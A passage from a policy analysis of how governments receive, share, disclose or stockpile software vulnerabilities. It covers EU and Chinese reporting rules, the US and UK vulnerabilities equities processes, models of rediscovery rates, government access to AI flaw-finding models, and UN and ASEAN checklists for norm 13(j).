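On average, a government holds *N* = *rW* unfixed flaws, where *r* is the number reported per day and *W* is the average number of days until a fix. If manufacturers had reported all 141 of those exploited flaws to the EU and taken 14 days to fix each one, the EU would have held about eight unfixed flaws at any time. If companies reported 20,000 flaws a year to China's ministry and took 30 days to fix each one, the ministry would hold about 1,600. Both examples rest on guesses, but a duty to report every flaw leaves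 a government holding many more unfixed flaws at once.

Eight flaws could still do a lot of damage, and the EU shares them widely. If each of the 28 bodies had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak that year would be about 25%.

The delegated regulation therefore lets the first national team delay passing on a report. It can do so only if the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit and restrictions on handling the information wouldn't be enough. One of four further conditions must also hold:

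- The manufacturer expects to have a remedy within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect themselves without sending the whole report.
- The team learned of the flaw while mediating a disclosure under NIS2.

A team can also withhold a report from a counterpart that attackers have broken into or that seems unable to keep secrets. If attackers compromise the platform, teams can stop sharing reports through it. ENISA normally still sees everything, but in particularly exceptional cases the manufacturer can limit what it sees of the 72-hour notification to general information about the product and the attack.

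These are sensible safeguards, but AI may make one of the exceptions the usual case. The Commission expected reports to contain enough information for an easy attack only "in rare cases". In the cohttp test, an AI agent needed less than a minute and a rough hint. If most reports now contain that much information, national teams could justify delaying many of them until a fix exists, and other countries would lose their early warning. Teams should send a workaround immediately, even if they hold back the details.

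The delegated regulation also doesn't stop a national team from passing a report to its country's intelligence service. The temptation is probably limited, since somebody else is already using the flaw and a fix may come soon. But the EU would be better placed to criticise China if its law clearly prohibited this.

### The evidence on China's practice

There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can access the flaws companies report. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners in CNCERT/CC's database included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner was Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that the researchers connect to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem.

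The MSS also has its own vulnerability database, separate from the 2021 reporting duty. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 security companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They conclude that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for offensive use. People sometimes miscite the 1,955 figure as the number of flaws companies report under the 2021 rules.

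It is harder to show that spies have used flaws that companies reported under the law. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more zero-days after the rules took effect and called this a "likely" result of them, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. They also cite 2017 research indicating that the MSS database delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers could use them. That research is evidence of how the MSS behaves, but it predates the 2021 rules.

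*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, goes further and states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* argues that the laws, along with hacking competitions and contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, and the USCC exists to examine risks from China, so both have reason to emphasise the danger. Still, an intelligence service with access to thousands of unfixed flaws is unlikely to ignore them.

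China's rules include safeguards against private misuse. They prohibit illegal sales of flaws, require collectors to prevent leaks, and keep most details secret until the maker acts. On 10 November 2026, 18 platforms that collect flaws signed a voluntary code with the ministry's platform. TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the code covers how they collect, assess, handle and publish flaws. None of these safeguards addresses the concern that the state will use the reports.

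Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC published fewer flaws in its database after the Chinese rules took effect, and that it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022. They attribute the fall to waiting for patches. Their findings weaken a possible argument for the Chinese system, that a ministry with all the reports can spot the most dangerous flaws and push companies to fix them.

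Knowing about flaws also doesn't make operators install fixes. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), which summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che, gives figures on the PHP flaws from the internet-scanning company Censys. A week after disclosure, operators had patched more than a quarter of the potentially vulnerable servers in the United States, compared with 4% in China. The reporting law may have had nothing to do with that gap, but the figures give little reason to think that central control speeds up patching.

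A duty to report exploited flaws seems worth the risk, because attackers already know about them and defenders can act on a warning. A duty to report every unfixed flaw doesn't seem worth it, because it gives the authorities far more undisclosed flaws than they can use for defence, and AI adds to the collection every month.

### Legal protection for researchers

Reporting a flaw can be risky for the finder if the law treats the testing as a crime. *Policy Pulse*, a bulletin for the security research community, describes a briefing that the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform Britain's Computer Misuse Act, published at the CyberUK 2026 conference. The briefing lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States as places that protect researchers, but Britain has no statutory defence.

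The US protection is weaker than its place on that list suggests. Under a federal policy in place since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind courts, state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. In the EU, the preamble to NIS2 encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but protection still varies by country.

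How far these protections cover automated testing depends mostly on where the tests run. A researcher who downloads open-source code and scans it with an AI system on a private computer doesn't break into anyone else's machine, so laws against unauthorised access are a small concern, even if the scan covers ten thousand projects. Most of the large vulnerability totals from Anthropic and OpenAI come from reading code.

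Testing other people's live systems is riskier. CyberUp proposes that British courts consider whether the benefit outweighed the harm, whether the researcher acted proportionately, what they intended and whether they were competent. A person who tests one website and stops at the first sign of a flaw could meet all four criteria. Even an operator with good intentions would find it much harder to show that an AI agent acted proportionately on each of ten thousand websites, especially if it copied customer records from one or crashed another.

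A workable legal protection could require the operator to limit how hard the agent tests each system, keep a full record of the testing, prevent the agent from collecting personal data, and make it follow a website's published testing rules. Protecting all automated testing would be a mistake because a criminal scanning the internet for victims could claim to be a researcher, but without any protection, large-scale testing would be left mainly to people who don't care about the law.

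### Duties for AI companies that find flaws in bulk

Both laws put their strictest duties on the company that makes the product. An AI company that finds thousands of flaws in other people's software has no duty to report them under Article 14, and Duan and Xie interpret Chinese law as only encouraging it to report. Anthropic may have held up to about 4,100 confirmed but unreported flaws in November 2026, many more than manufacturers would report to the EU in years at the current rate of exploitation.

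360 Security Technology is a similar company in China. *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports founder Zhou Hongyi's claim that the company's AI model had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. State bodies have therefore seen at least that many. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the company's chief executive said in 2017 that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

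The simplest new duty would require large AI finders to tell the maintainer about each serious flaw within a fixed time of confirming it. This would stop a company from withholding serious flaws indefinitely, and maintainers could still set the pace for reports of less serious ones.

A duty to send the same details to a government would be much worse. Every country that passed such a law would have a collection of unfixed flaws like the Chinese ministry's, and companies that work internationally would have to report the same flaws to all of those governments.

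Regulators could instead require AI companies to report only totals for the confirmed flaws they hold. To make the totals harder to falsify, a company could give the regulator a hash of each finding on the day it confirms the flaw. An auditor could later check a random sample of the findings against their hashes. A company could still hide a flaw by never recording it, so the auditor would also need access to the scanning records. A thief who broke into the regulator's system would get totals and hashes, which are of little use for an attack.

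## Deciding whether a state discloses or keeps a flaw

Governments learn about unfixed flaws from companies' reports, and many also find or buy flaws themselves. They can tell the maintainer about a flaw or keep it secret and use it. The few governments that have published rules for this choice expect officials to discuss flaws one at a time, which is hard when an AI system finds hundreds in a week.

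### Why states keep flaws

An intelligence service can use a zero-day to read a foreign ministry's email or watch a hacking group prepare an attack. Police use flaws too, because encryption often stops them from reading a suspect's phone. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the resulting market in hacking tools. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice.

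A state's targets and its own citizens run the same software. A state usually can't get a flaw fixed in its own hospitals without also getting it fixed on its targets' computers. While the state keeps the flaw secret, anyone else who learns of it can attack those hospitals.

The best-known example is EternalBlue, an attack on a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built and, according to press reports, used for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the agency's secret tools and published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, probably after a warning from the NSA. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The attackers didn't have to rediscover the flaw because the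 tool had been stolen and published, and the patch came too late for operators who were slow to install it.

### Two readings of norm 13(j)

Norm 13(j) doesn't mention flaws that a state finds itself. On a narrow reading, it covers only how a government handles other people's reports, so a state with a good reporting service could keep its own discoveries secret. The norm's voluntary status supports this reading.

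On a broader reading, the norm applies to a government that finds a flaw just as it does to any other finder, because a government can hardly encourage responsible reporting while exempting itself. The norm's stated purpose favours this reading.

The impartial frameworks that the experts recommended in 2021 would have little use if states had to disclose every flaw, but a state that keeps flaws without one is ignoring the experts' advice. Other governments can therefore reasonably ask a state how it decides, although they can't cite 13(j) to demand that it disclose every flaw.

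### The US process, step by step

The US procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), began under the Obama administration. The Trump administration published the VEP charter on 15 November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers leak had led to calls for openness (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the first public explanation of how the government makes these decisions.

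A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. An Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose or keep it. The board has members from ten bodies: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

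| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The agency that has the flaw submits it and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notification | The secretariat tells the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Response | Agencies with an interest agree or object | 5 business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the agencies that disagree look for a compromise | 7 business days |
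| Decision | The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Appeal | An agency that disputes the result takes it to the National Security Council process | No fixed limit |
| Disclosure | The government tells the maintainer | 7 business days where possible |
| Reconsideration | The board looks again at each flaw it kept | Every year |

Agencies weigh four kinds of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether operators would install a patch. The operational ones include how useful the flaw is for intelligence or policing and whether another method would work as well. The other two concern how companies and how foreign partners would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

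The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations, but it favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as sharing a workaround without revealing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

AI has probably changed the likelihood that attackers will find the flaw more than it has changed the other considerations. An estimate made in January may be badly wrong by March if a stronger model comes out in February, but the next scheduled review could be ten months away.

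### What the US process leaves out

Some flaws are exempt from the process because of agreements with partners or because they are part of sensitive operations. A classified annex sets out the details. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

Agreements with private sellers can create a similar gap. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. An agency that rents an AI hacking service could likewise have a working attack but no description of the flaw to submit.

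Little is reported publicly about these decisions. US law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to send Congress a classified report each year with the number of flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed, plus an unclassified appendix, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The appendix, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is three short paragraphs long. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year; 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years.

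Those ten are official evidence that the government kept some flaws and later decided to disclose them. But without the number it still keeps, outsiders can't tell whether the 39 it disclosed were most of the flaws it considered or only a few. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws maintainers have patched, so they can't tell whether disclosure led to fixes.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review. That figure doesn't account for how long the agency used each flaw before disclosing it, or how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were. An agency could reach 91% by disclosing 910 minor flaws and keeping 90 dangerous ones.

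### The United Kingdom and other countries

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in November 2018. A technical panel of intelligence experts, including some from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers each flaw first. If the panel can't agree or wants to keep the flaw secret, the case goes to an equities board with members from other parts of government. The head of the NCSC chairs an oversight committee and can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ or the foreign secretary.

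Like the US government, GCHQ prefers disclosure by default and reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. Its exceptions are easier to see than the US government's because it published them. They include flaws that a partner country has already reviewed through a similar process and flaws in unsupported products. The second exception is harder to justify than it seems, because a hospital warned about a flaw in an unsupported scanner could still disconnect it.

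| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Ten departments and agencies | Mainly GCHQ, with other departments on the board |
| Who runs it | NSA secretariat, White House director | GCHQ, with a senior role for the NCSC |
| Exceptions | In a classified annex | Main categories published |
| Outside checks | Reports to Congress | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Published numbers | A few totals | No regular totals |

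The US board includes more departments with an economic interest in safe software. Britain has the better outside check, since the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can review how GCHQ reaches its decisions. Canada and Australia have also published principles, so the four clearest examples all belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Most states with hacking units have published nothing comparable, so other governments can't judge their processes, however careful those may be.

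### How long a kept flaw stays exclusive

A kept flaw is worth less, and endangers more people, once somebody else finds it. Suppose a government holds *N* flaws that nobody else knows about, and other people find a share *r* of the remaining ones each year. After *t* years, *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* of them are still known only to the government.

The two best-known estimates of *r* both date from 2017. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied a private collection of just over 200 exploits, or working attacks, from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, other people publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,000 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% had at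 least two independent finders within a year.

| Share found by others each year | Exclusive after 1 year, out of 100 | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 84 | 75 | 12 years |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 85 | 61 | 44 | 4 years |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 80 | 51 | 33 | 3 years |
| 60% (an assumption for the AI era) | 40 | 6 | 1 | 9 months |

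The 60% rate is assumed, not measured. It falls between the rates for the two flaws in the earlier embargo example, where hostile finders would almost certainly discover the easy flaw within a year but would have only an 18% chance of discovering the difficult one.

RAND's estimate of how often others find the same flaw is probably too low for a government's purposes. It counts only public disclosures, so it would miss a flaw that Russian intelligence also found and kept secret. The flaws RAND studied also came from professionals who wanted ones that would stay undiscovered. Still, the data resemble a government's holdings much more closely than a public bug tracker does.

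The higher estimate has the opposite problem, because Chrome and Android attract many researchers, who earn bounties for looking in the same places with similar tools. Duplicate reports are therefore more common there than for an obscure industrial controller. The estimate also depends on how carefully each project recorded its duplicates.

Neither estimate justifies treating *r* as constant, because some flaws disappear quickly while others last for a decade. RAND also found that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, whereas a steady rate of 5.7% a year would have eliminated only 8% of them in that time.

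AI would probably widen this difference. Suppose a government holds 100 flaws, half easy to find and half difficult, and each year others find 90% of the remaining easy ones and 10% of the remaining difficult ones. After one year, 50 are still known only to the government, the same as with a uniform rate of 50%. After three years, about 36 are left, nearly all of them difficult, compared with 12 or 13 at the uniform rate. An average rate measured on easy flaws can therefore greatly understate how long a government's long-term collection will last.

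### The case that AI makes disclosure cheaper

One prediction is that AI will lead governments to disclose more flaws, because other people will soon find most of the flaws a government finds. Good evidence supports this premise for popular software. Linux's developers receive duplicate reports daily, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably speeding up discovery and exploitation.

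Software makers also have the same tools as spies. According to a Microsoft presentation described in a ProPublica article reprinted by Techdirt, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026 alone. If an intelligence service was relying on a SharePoint flaw that spring, Microsoft might have found it. Others are much less likely to find a flaw in software that only a few organisations use, because they may not be scanning it.

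The next premise, that a flaw loses most of its value once other people know about it, is only partly true because operators patch slowly. If a target takes six weeks to install a fix, an intelligence service can keep using the flaw against it for six weeks after disclosure. The state therefore loses even less by disclosing the flaw, which strengthens the argument.

A government gives up little by disclosing a flaw it would soon lose anyway, and it gains safer hospitals and banks at home. Arithmetic supports this where *r*, the yearly chance that someone else finds the flaw, is high. The expected time before someone else finds it falls from about 17 years when *r* is 5.7% to about 13 months when *r* is 60%.

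However, a flaw's short useful life can encourage a government to use it quickly and widely. An agency that once saved a flaw for a single important target might use it against fifty targets in a month, then disclose it on schedule and look responsible despite having done more hacking.

### The case that AI leads to hoarding

The opposite prediction is based on the premise that flaws have become cheap to find and replace. Calif's first working attack on Java took about three hours in all and less than $200 worth of AI use. An intelligence service needs attacks that are more reliable than a demonstration, but even if each cost a hundred times as much, 60 would cost about $1.2 million.

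The next step in the argument is that governments will collect more flaws because they can, and because they want spares for the ones they lose. This is plausible but not certain. A service that can find a new flaw in an afternoon has less reason to store old ones and gives up less when it discloses one. If flaws are easy to replace, governments could therefore end up keeping either more of them or fewer.

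The last premise is that case-by-case review can't keep up. If the US board meets for three hours a month and spends ten minutes on each disputed flaw, it can decide 216 cases a year. That is enough to handle about 4,300 submissions a year if agencies dispute 5% of them, but only 432 if they dispute half. The process is therefore as vulnerable to disagreement as to volume. Agencies may also stop reading submissions properly and agree to everything, in which case the process would formally continue without anyone weighing the risks.

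The rule for flaws that nobody has time to review matters more than the number of meetings. An overloaded process leads to hoarding if those flaws stay secret while they wait, but not if the government discloses them automatically after a few weeks.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer whose argument Ofonagoro summarises, suggests that software makers could find and fix flaws fast enough to shrink the supply that governments depend on. A government might then hold fewer flaws than today, but their scarcity would make each one more valuable and the government more reluctant to disclose it.

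### The facts that would decide between them

Both predictions can be right. If a government adds *a* new flaws each year and loses a share *r* of its exclusive ones, its exclusive collection settles at roughly *a*/*r*. To keep 100 exclusive flaws, it needs about six new ones a year at RAND's loss rate and 60 at the assumed AI-era rate. If AI multiplies both *a* and *r* by ten, the collection stays the same size, but the government must decide whether to disclose or keep ten times as many flaws each year.

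| Fact to measure | Result that favours more disclosure | Result that favours more hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kept flaws that others find within 90 days | High, including in less common software | High only for easy flaws |
| Cost of replacing a lost flaw | Low, and agencies keep few spares | Low, and agencies build up spares |
| New flaws found in code that AI has scanned repeatedly | Few, and of little use for spying | Few, but valuable |
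| Share of submissions that agencies dispute | Small | Large |
| Time from finding a flaw to a decision | Days | Months |

Governments already have most of the information needed to measure how often someone else finds a flaw they have kept secret. Each time a flaw receives a CVE, an agency could check whether the flaw was on its secret list and record how long it had been there. ODNI could then publish a yearly rediscovery rate without describing any flaw. This rate would be far more useful than another estimate from a browser's bug tracker, and an adversary would probably learn little from a single percentage.

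### Government access to flaw-finding models in 2026

The US government has several ways to access the strongest AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements in 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Insurance Journal, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

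On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

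The order rules out mandatory licensing, but only part of the arrangement is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the agency may or may not tell them the result. Some public evidence about models may also be disappearing. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

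In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies taking part. The White House had earlier told developers that the programme wouldn't include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Nextgov, 2026, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). Neither the NSA nor any other intelligence service needs a special agreement to use those.

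Early access could help defenders a lot, because for up to 30 days the government might be one of very few organisations able to find flaws that only the new model can find. It could warn maintainers before others find the same flaws. An agency that wanted to collect flaws could also use this period to do so. The order allows for agreements on how the government may use a model, but it sets no rule for what happens to flaws found during the access period and doesn't mention the VEP.

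The charter should still apply, since it covers newly discovered flaws however an agency finds them. An agency could avoid it in two obvious ways. It might treat a developer's confidentiality terms as a partner agreement that exempts the flaw, or it might leave thousands of AI findings unconfirmed and argue that they aren't yet vulnerabilities. Nothing public shows that the NSA has done either, but an updated charter should rule out both.

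### Official plans for AI-found flaws

The order does include a plan for finding flaws defensively, through a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning, confirms vulnerabilities and helps distribute patches. The government named it Gold Eagle, and *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, says it also coordinates disclosure. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

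The NSA helps run the clearinghouse's parent programme and also breaks into foreign networks, so companies will want to know whether a flaw they submit could be used in an attack. A written rule barring anyone from using Gold Eagle's reports in attacks would address that concern better than general assurances. The NSA would lose little under such a rule, because it can search for flaws itself.

Congress has also treated AI-found flaws mainly as a problem of defence. On 17 November a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) asked the Director of National Intelligence to launch a national effort to find flaws using AI and to develop, test and install fixes. The director's office also compiles the yearly VEP figures for Congress, so the unclassified appendix to those figures would be a natural place to report how many AI-found flaws the government discloses.

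### What is known about stockpiling

Accounts of how the NSA uses these models are less certain than the order itself. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources saying the agency was using Mythos, but it wasn't clear how. Other organisations with access mostly used the model to scan their own systems. The government has done some of this too, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reported in June that testing with Mythos had found flaws in secret US systems.

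By early June, the Financial Times had reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive work and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, states that the agency is using the model for offensive operations, but Curry (2026), in another summary, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that it is unclear whether Mythos has a role in live operations.

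| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The US government keeps some flaws | The VEP charter, ten reconsidered flaws, EternalBlue | Documented |
| Chinese intelligence can see flaws that companies report | Research on who has access to the government's databases | Well supported |
| The NSA uses Mythos | Unnamed sources in several news reports | Probable |
| The NSA uses Mythos in live attacks | Conflicting summaries of one report | Uncertain |
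| A government holds a large stock of AI-found flaws | Motive and ability, but no public count | Conjecture |

The last claim is a reasonable suspicion. Several governments have the tools, the staff and a history of keeping flaws, and they would have little reason to announce a stockpile. But using a model for offensive work doesn't require a stockpile. An agency could use it to write attacks for flaws that are already public, to move through a network after a break-in, or to find a flaw when the agency needs one for an operation.

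That last use is a problem for any rule based on counting flaws. An agency that can find a usable flaw in most products within hours could truthfully report an empty stockpile and still break into almost anything. For such an agency, the model and the computers that run it would matter more than saved flaws.

### Reviewing flaws in bulk

Several people with experience of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) now want to change it. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for offensive use. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) also calls for an updated VEP, along with independent checks before AI companies give more people access to flaw-finding models. The reforms most often discussed are bulk review, disclosure by default and expiry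 dates.

In a bulk review, officials set one rule for a group of flaws. For example, they could require agencies to disclose every flaw in software that hospitals commonly use. If an AI scan found 1,000 flaws and 900 fell under such rules, officials would have to discuss only the other 100.

The danger of deciding in bulk is that an agency could also keep flaws that way. A rule that exempts from disclosure everything "relevant to foreign intelligence" would cover most of the world's software. A sensible policy would therefore let agencies disclose flaws in bulk but require a separate argument for each one they want to keep. Officials would also have to check how flaws combine, since two minor ones can together allow a serious attack.

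Disclosing flaws in bulk also makes the government a major source of vulnerability reports. Like Anthropic or OpenAI, it should send them at a pace maintainers can handle. It should also pay for patches and start recording how many of its reports lead to a fix.

### Disclosure by default

The US and British governments already describe disclosure as their normal preference. A default would go further than a preference because it would take effect even if officials made no decision. The government would have to tell the maintainer about a flaw unless the board decided within, say, 30 days to keep it secret.

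This default would address the overload problem, because delay would no longer favour secrecy. It would also give an agency that wants to keep a flaw a reason to submit its case quickly. Intelligence officials could fairly object that automatic disclosure might expose an operation in progress, or reveal a source if only one person could have known about the flaw. The board could allow short emergency extensions for those cases, as long as it reported how often it used them. Agencies could avoid the default by not submitting flaws, so the time should run from the day an agency confirms a flaw rather than the day it fills in the form.

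### Expiry dates

An expiry date would require a government to disclose a flaw after a fixed period unless officials decided again to keep it. The current yearly review is similar, but it was designed for flaws that last. At RAND's rate, other people find 5.7% of the collection between yearly reviews. At the assumed 60% yearly rate, they would find that share in about 23 days.

A year is therefore much too long for easy-to-find flaws in popular products, and a month would be closer to the old level of risk. For a hard-to-find flaw in rare equipment, a year may still be reasonable. The board could set the period by giving the product to a few widely available AI models and checking whether they find the same flaw. If they do, the government should disclose it at once, because other people can run the same test. If they don't, that is weak evidence that the flaw will stay undiscovered, and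 officials should repeat the test whenever a stronger model comes out.

Expiry dates could make agencies hurry to use flaws before they lose them, and an agency could replace each expired flaw with a new one. A limit on the total number of kept flaws would help with the second problem. If the limit were 50, an agency that had reached it would have to give up its least useful flaw to keep another, so officials would compare flaws with each other instead of judging them one at a time. Neither measure restrains an agency that finds flaws on demand. To restrain such an agency, the government would need rules about which targets and products its AI systems may search, and logs that an outside inspector can read.

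Disclosure by default is the most useful of these reforms, because it still works when officials have no time to review anything. Expiry dates are a good addition for flaws that officials decide to keep. Both reforms would need an inspector with access to the secret list, since the public can't see whether an agency has let a deadline pass.

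## Judging whether states meet the norm

Governments describe their own performance on norm 13(j) in checklists and surveys, and other governments judge it. No inspector checks whether a state meets the norm, and no court can rule that it has failed. In July 2026, Vanuatu's delegate asked the UN how anyone would know whether states are meeting their commitments, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). There is no good answer yet for 13(j), because most of the available evidence concerns whether a state has a disclosure policy, and very little of it covers what happens to vulnerability reports.

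### The draft UN checklist

In 2024 a United Nations working group attached a draft checklist of practical actions to its yearly report. The checklist is voluntary, covers all eleven norms, and is meant to help states get started, assess themselves and compare practices. It is still a draft because states made no substantive progress on it in the group's final phase in 2025, according to *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026), a study of how the EU carries out the norms.

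The checklist has six actions for 13(j). A state could tick every one of them while reports pile up unfixed.

| Action | How a state could tick it with a growing backlog | What would make the tick mean more |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt disclosure policies, including a coordinated disclosure process | Publish a policy and an email address, but hire nobody to read the reports | Yearly figures on reports received, answered and fixed |
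| With industry, develop guidance and incentives on reporting and managing flaws, on what to publish and on protecting sensitive data | Publish good guidance, which brings in more reports | Incentives for fixing flaws, such as pay for maintainers |
| Make international cooperation on reporting easier, including requests for help | Name a contact who has no time to reply | Regular tests of whether the contact replies |
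| Protect researchers and penetration testers in law | Pass the law, which also brings in more reports | Money for the team that receives them |
| Set up or join impartial frameworks for handling flaws, and curb their sale | Run a review process that keeps most flaws secret | Published numbers of flaws disclosed and kept |
| Use regional and other bodies to reach a shared understanding of disclosure | Attend the meetings | A plan for sharing work when one country's team is overloaded |

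A country could take all six actions and get a perfect score while its backlog of reports grows. If its coordinator can handle 20 reports a week but receives 50, 1,560 will be waiting after a year. The actions are worth taking, and legal protection for researchers matters a lot, but none of the six shortens the queue and two would probably lengthen it.

The six actions also leave out the half of the norm about sharing remedies, so a state could complete the list without telling another country how to protect itself. The closest action is under a different norm, 13(g), which covers critical infrastructure and suggests emergency warning networks for vulnerabilities.

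A state that keeps flaws for its own use would have the most trouble with an action under 13(i), the supply chain norm. This checklist item, based on one of the experts' 2021 suggestions, calls for measures that prohibit exploiting vulnerabilities in ICT products where this may compromise systems and networks. A government whose intelligence service breaks into foreign computers could hardly check it off honestly. Anyone judging a state on 13(j) should therefore look at its answers on 13(i) too.

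### ASEAN's longer list

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a more practical checklist. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and the UN's disarmament office started work on it in 2020, according to CSA's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity*, and ASEAN (2025) published the result. The checklist has 27 policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic steps for 13(j), though states don't need to take them all.

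Several of the steps concern what happens after a report arrives. A national response team investigates it and follows up. A government office passes confirmed flaws to the vendor and helps settle disputes. The response to a flaw in critical infrastructure depends on how severe the flaw is. Unlike the UN draft, the list also covers remedies, which states could report promptly to existing threat databases.

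An overloaded team would struggle to claim honestly that it had completed some of these steps. But the list sets no numerical targets, so a team that followed up one report in ten could still claim to follow up. Some steps, such as public bug bounties, would bring in more reports. No step covers how a government decides whether to keep a flaw for its own use.

Priyandita (2026) warns that the checklist could become "an annual box-ticking ritual" without the money to carry it out, and notes that capacity varies greatly among ASEAN's eleven members. Another norm, that states should prevent the misuse of ICTs on their territory, offers some evidence for this concern, since scam centres persist in several Southeast Asian countries, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school. Because outsiders can see scam centres but not a backlog of private vulnerability reports, a state could neglect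 the backlog for much longer before anyone complained.

### Self-reports and surveys

Shortly before the UN's July 2026 session, the EU presented an overview of how it implements the eleven norms. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says the overview follows the 2021 guidance and describes the EU's main laws, policies and structures. The EU plans to add more about individual member states. New Zealand praised the overview as a practical demonstration, and the Netherlands called it a perfect example of the voluntary self-reporting it would like all states to do.

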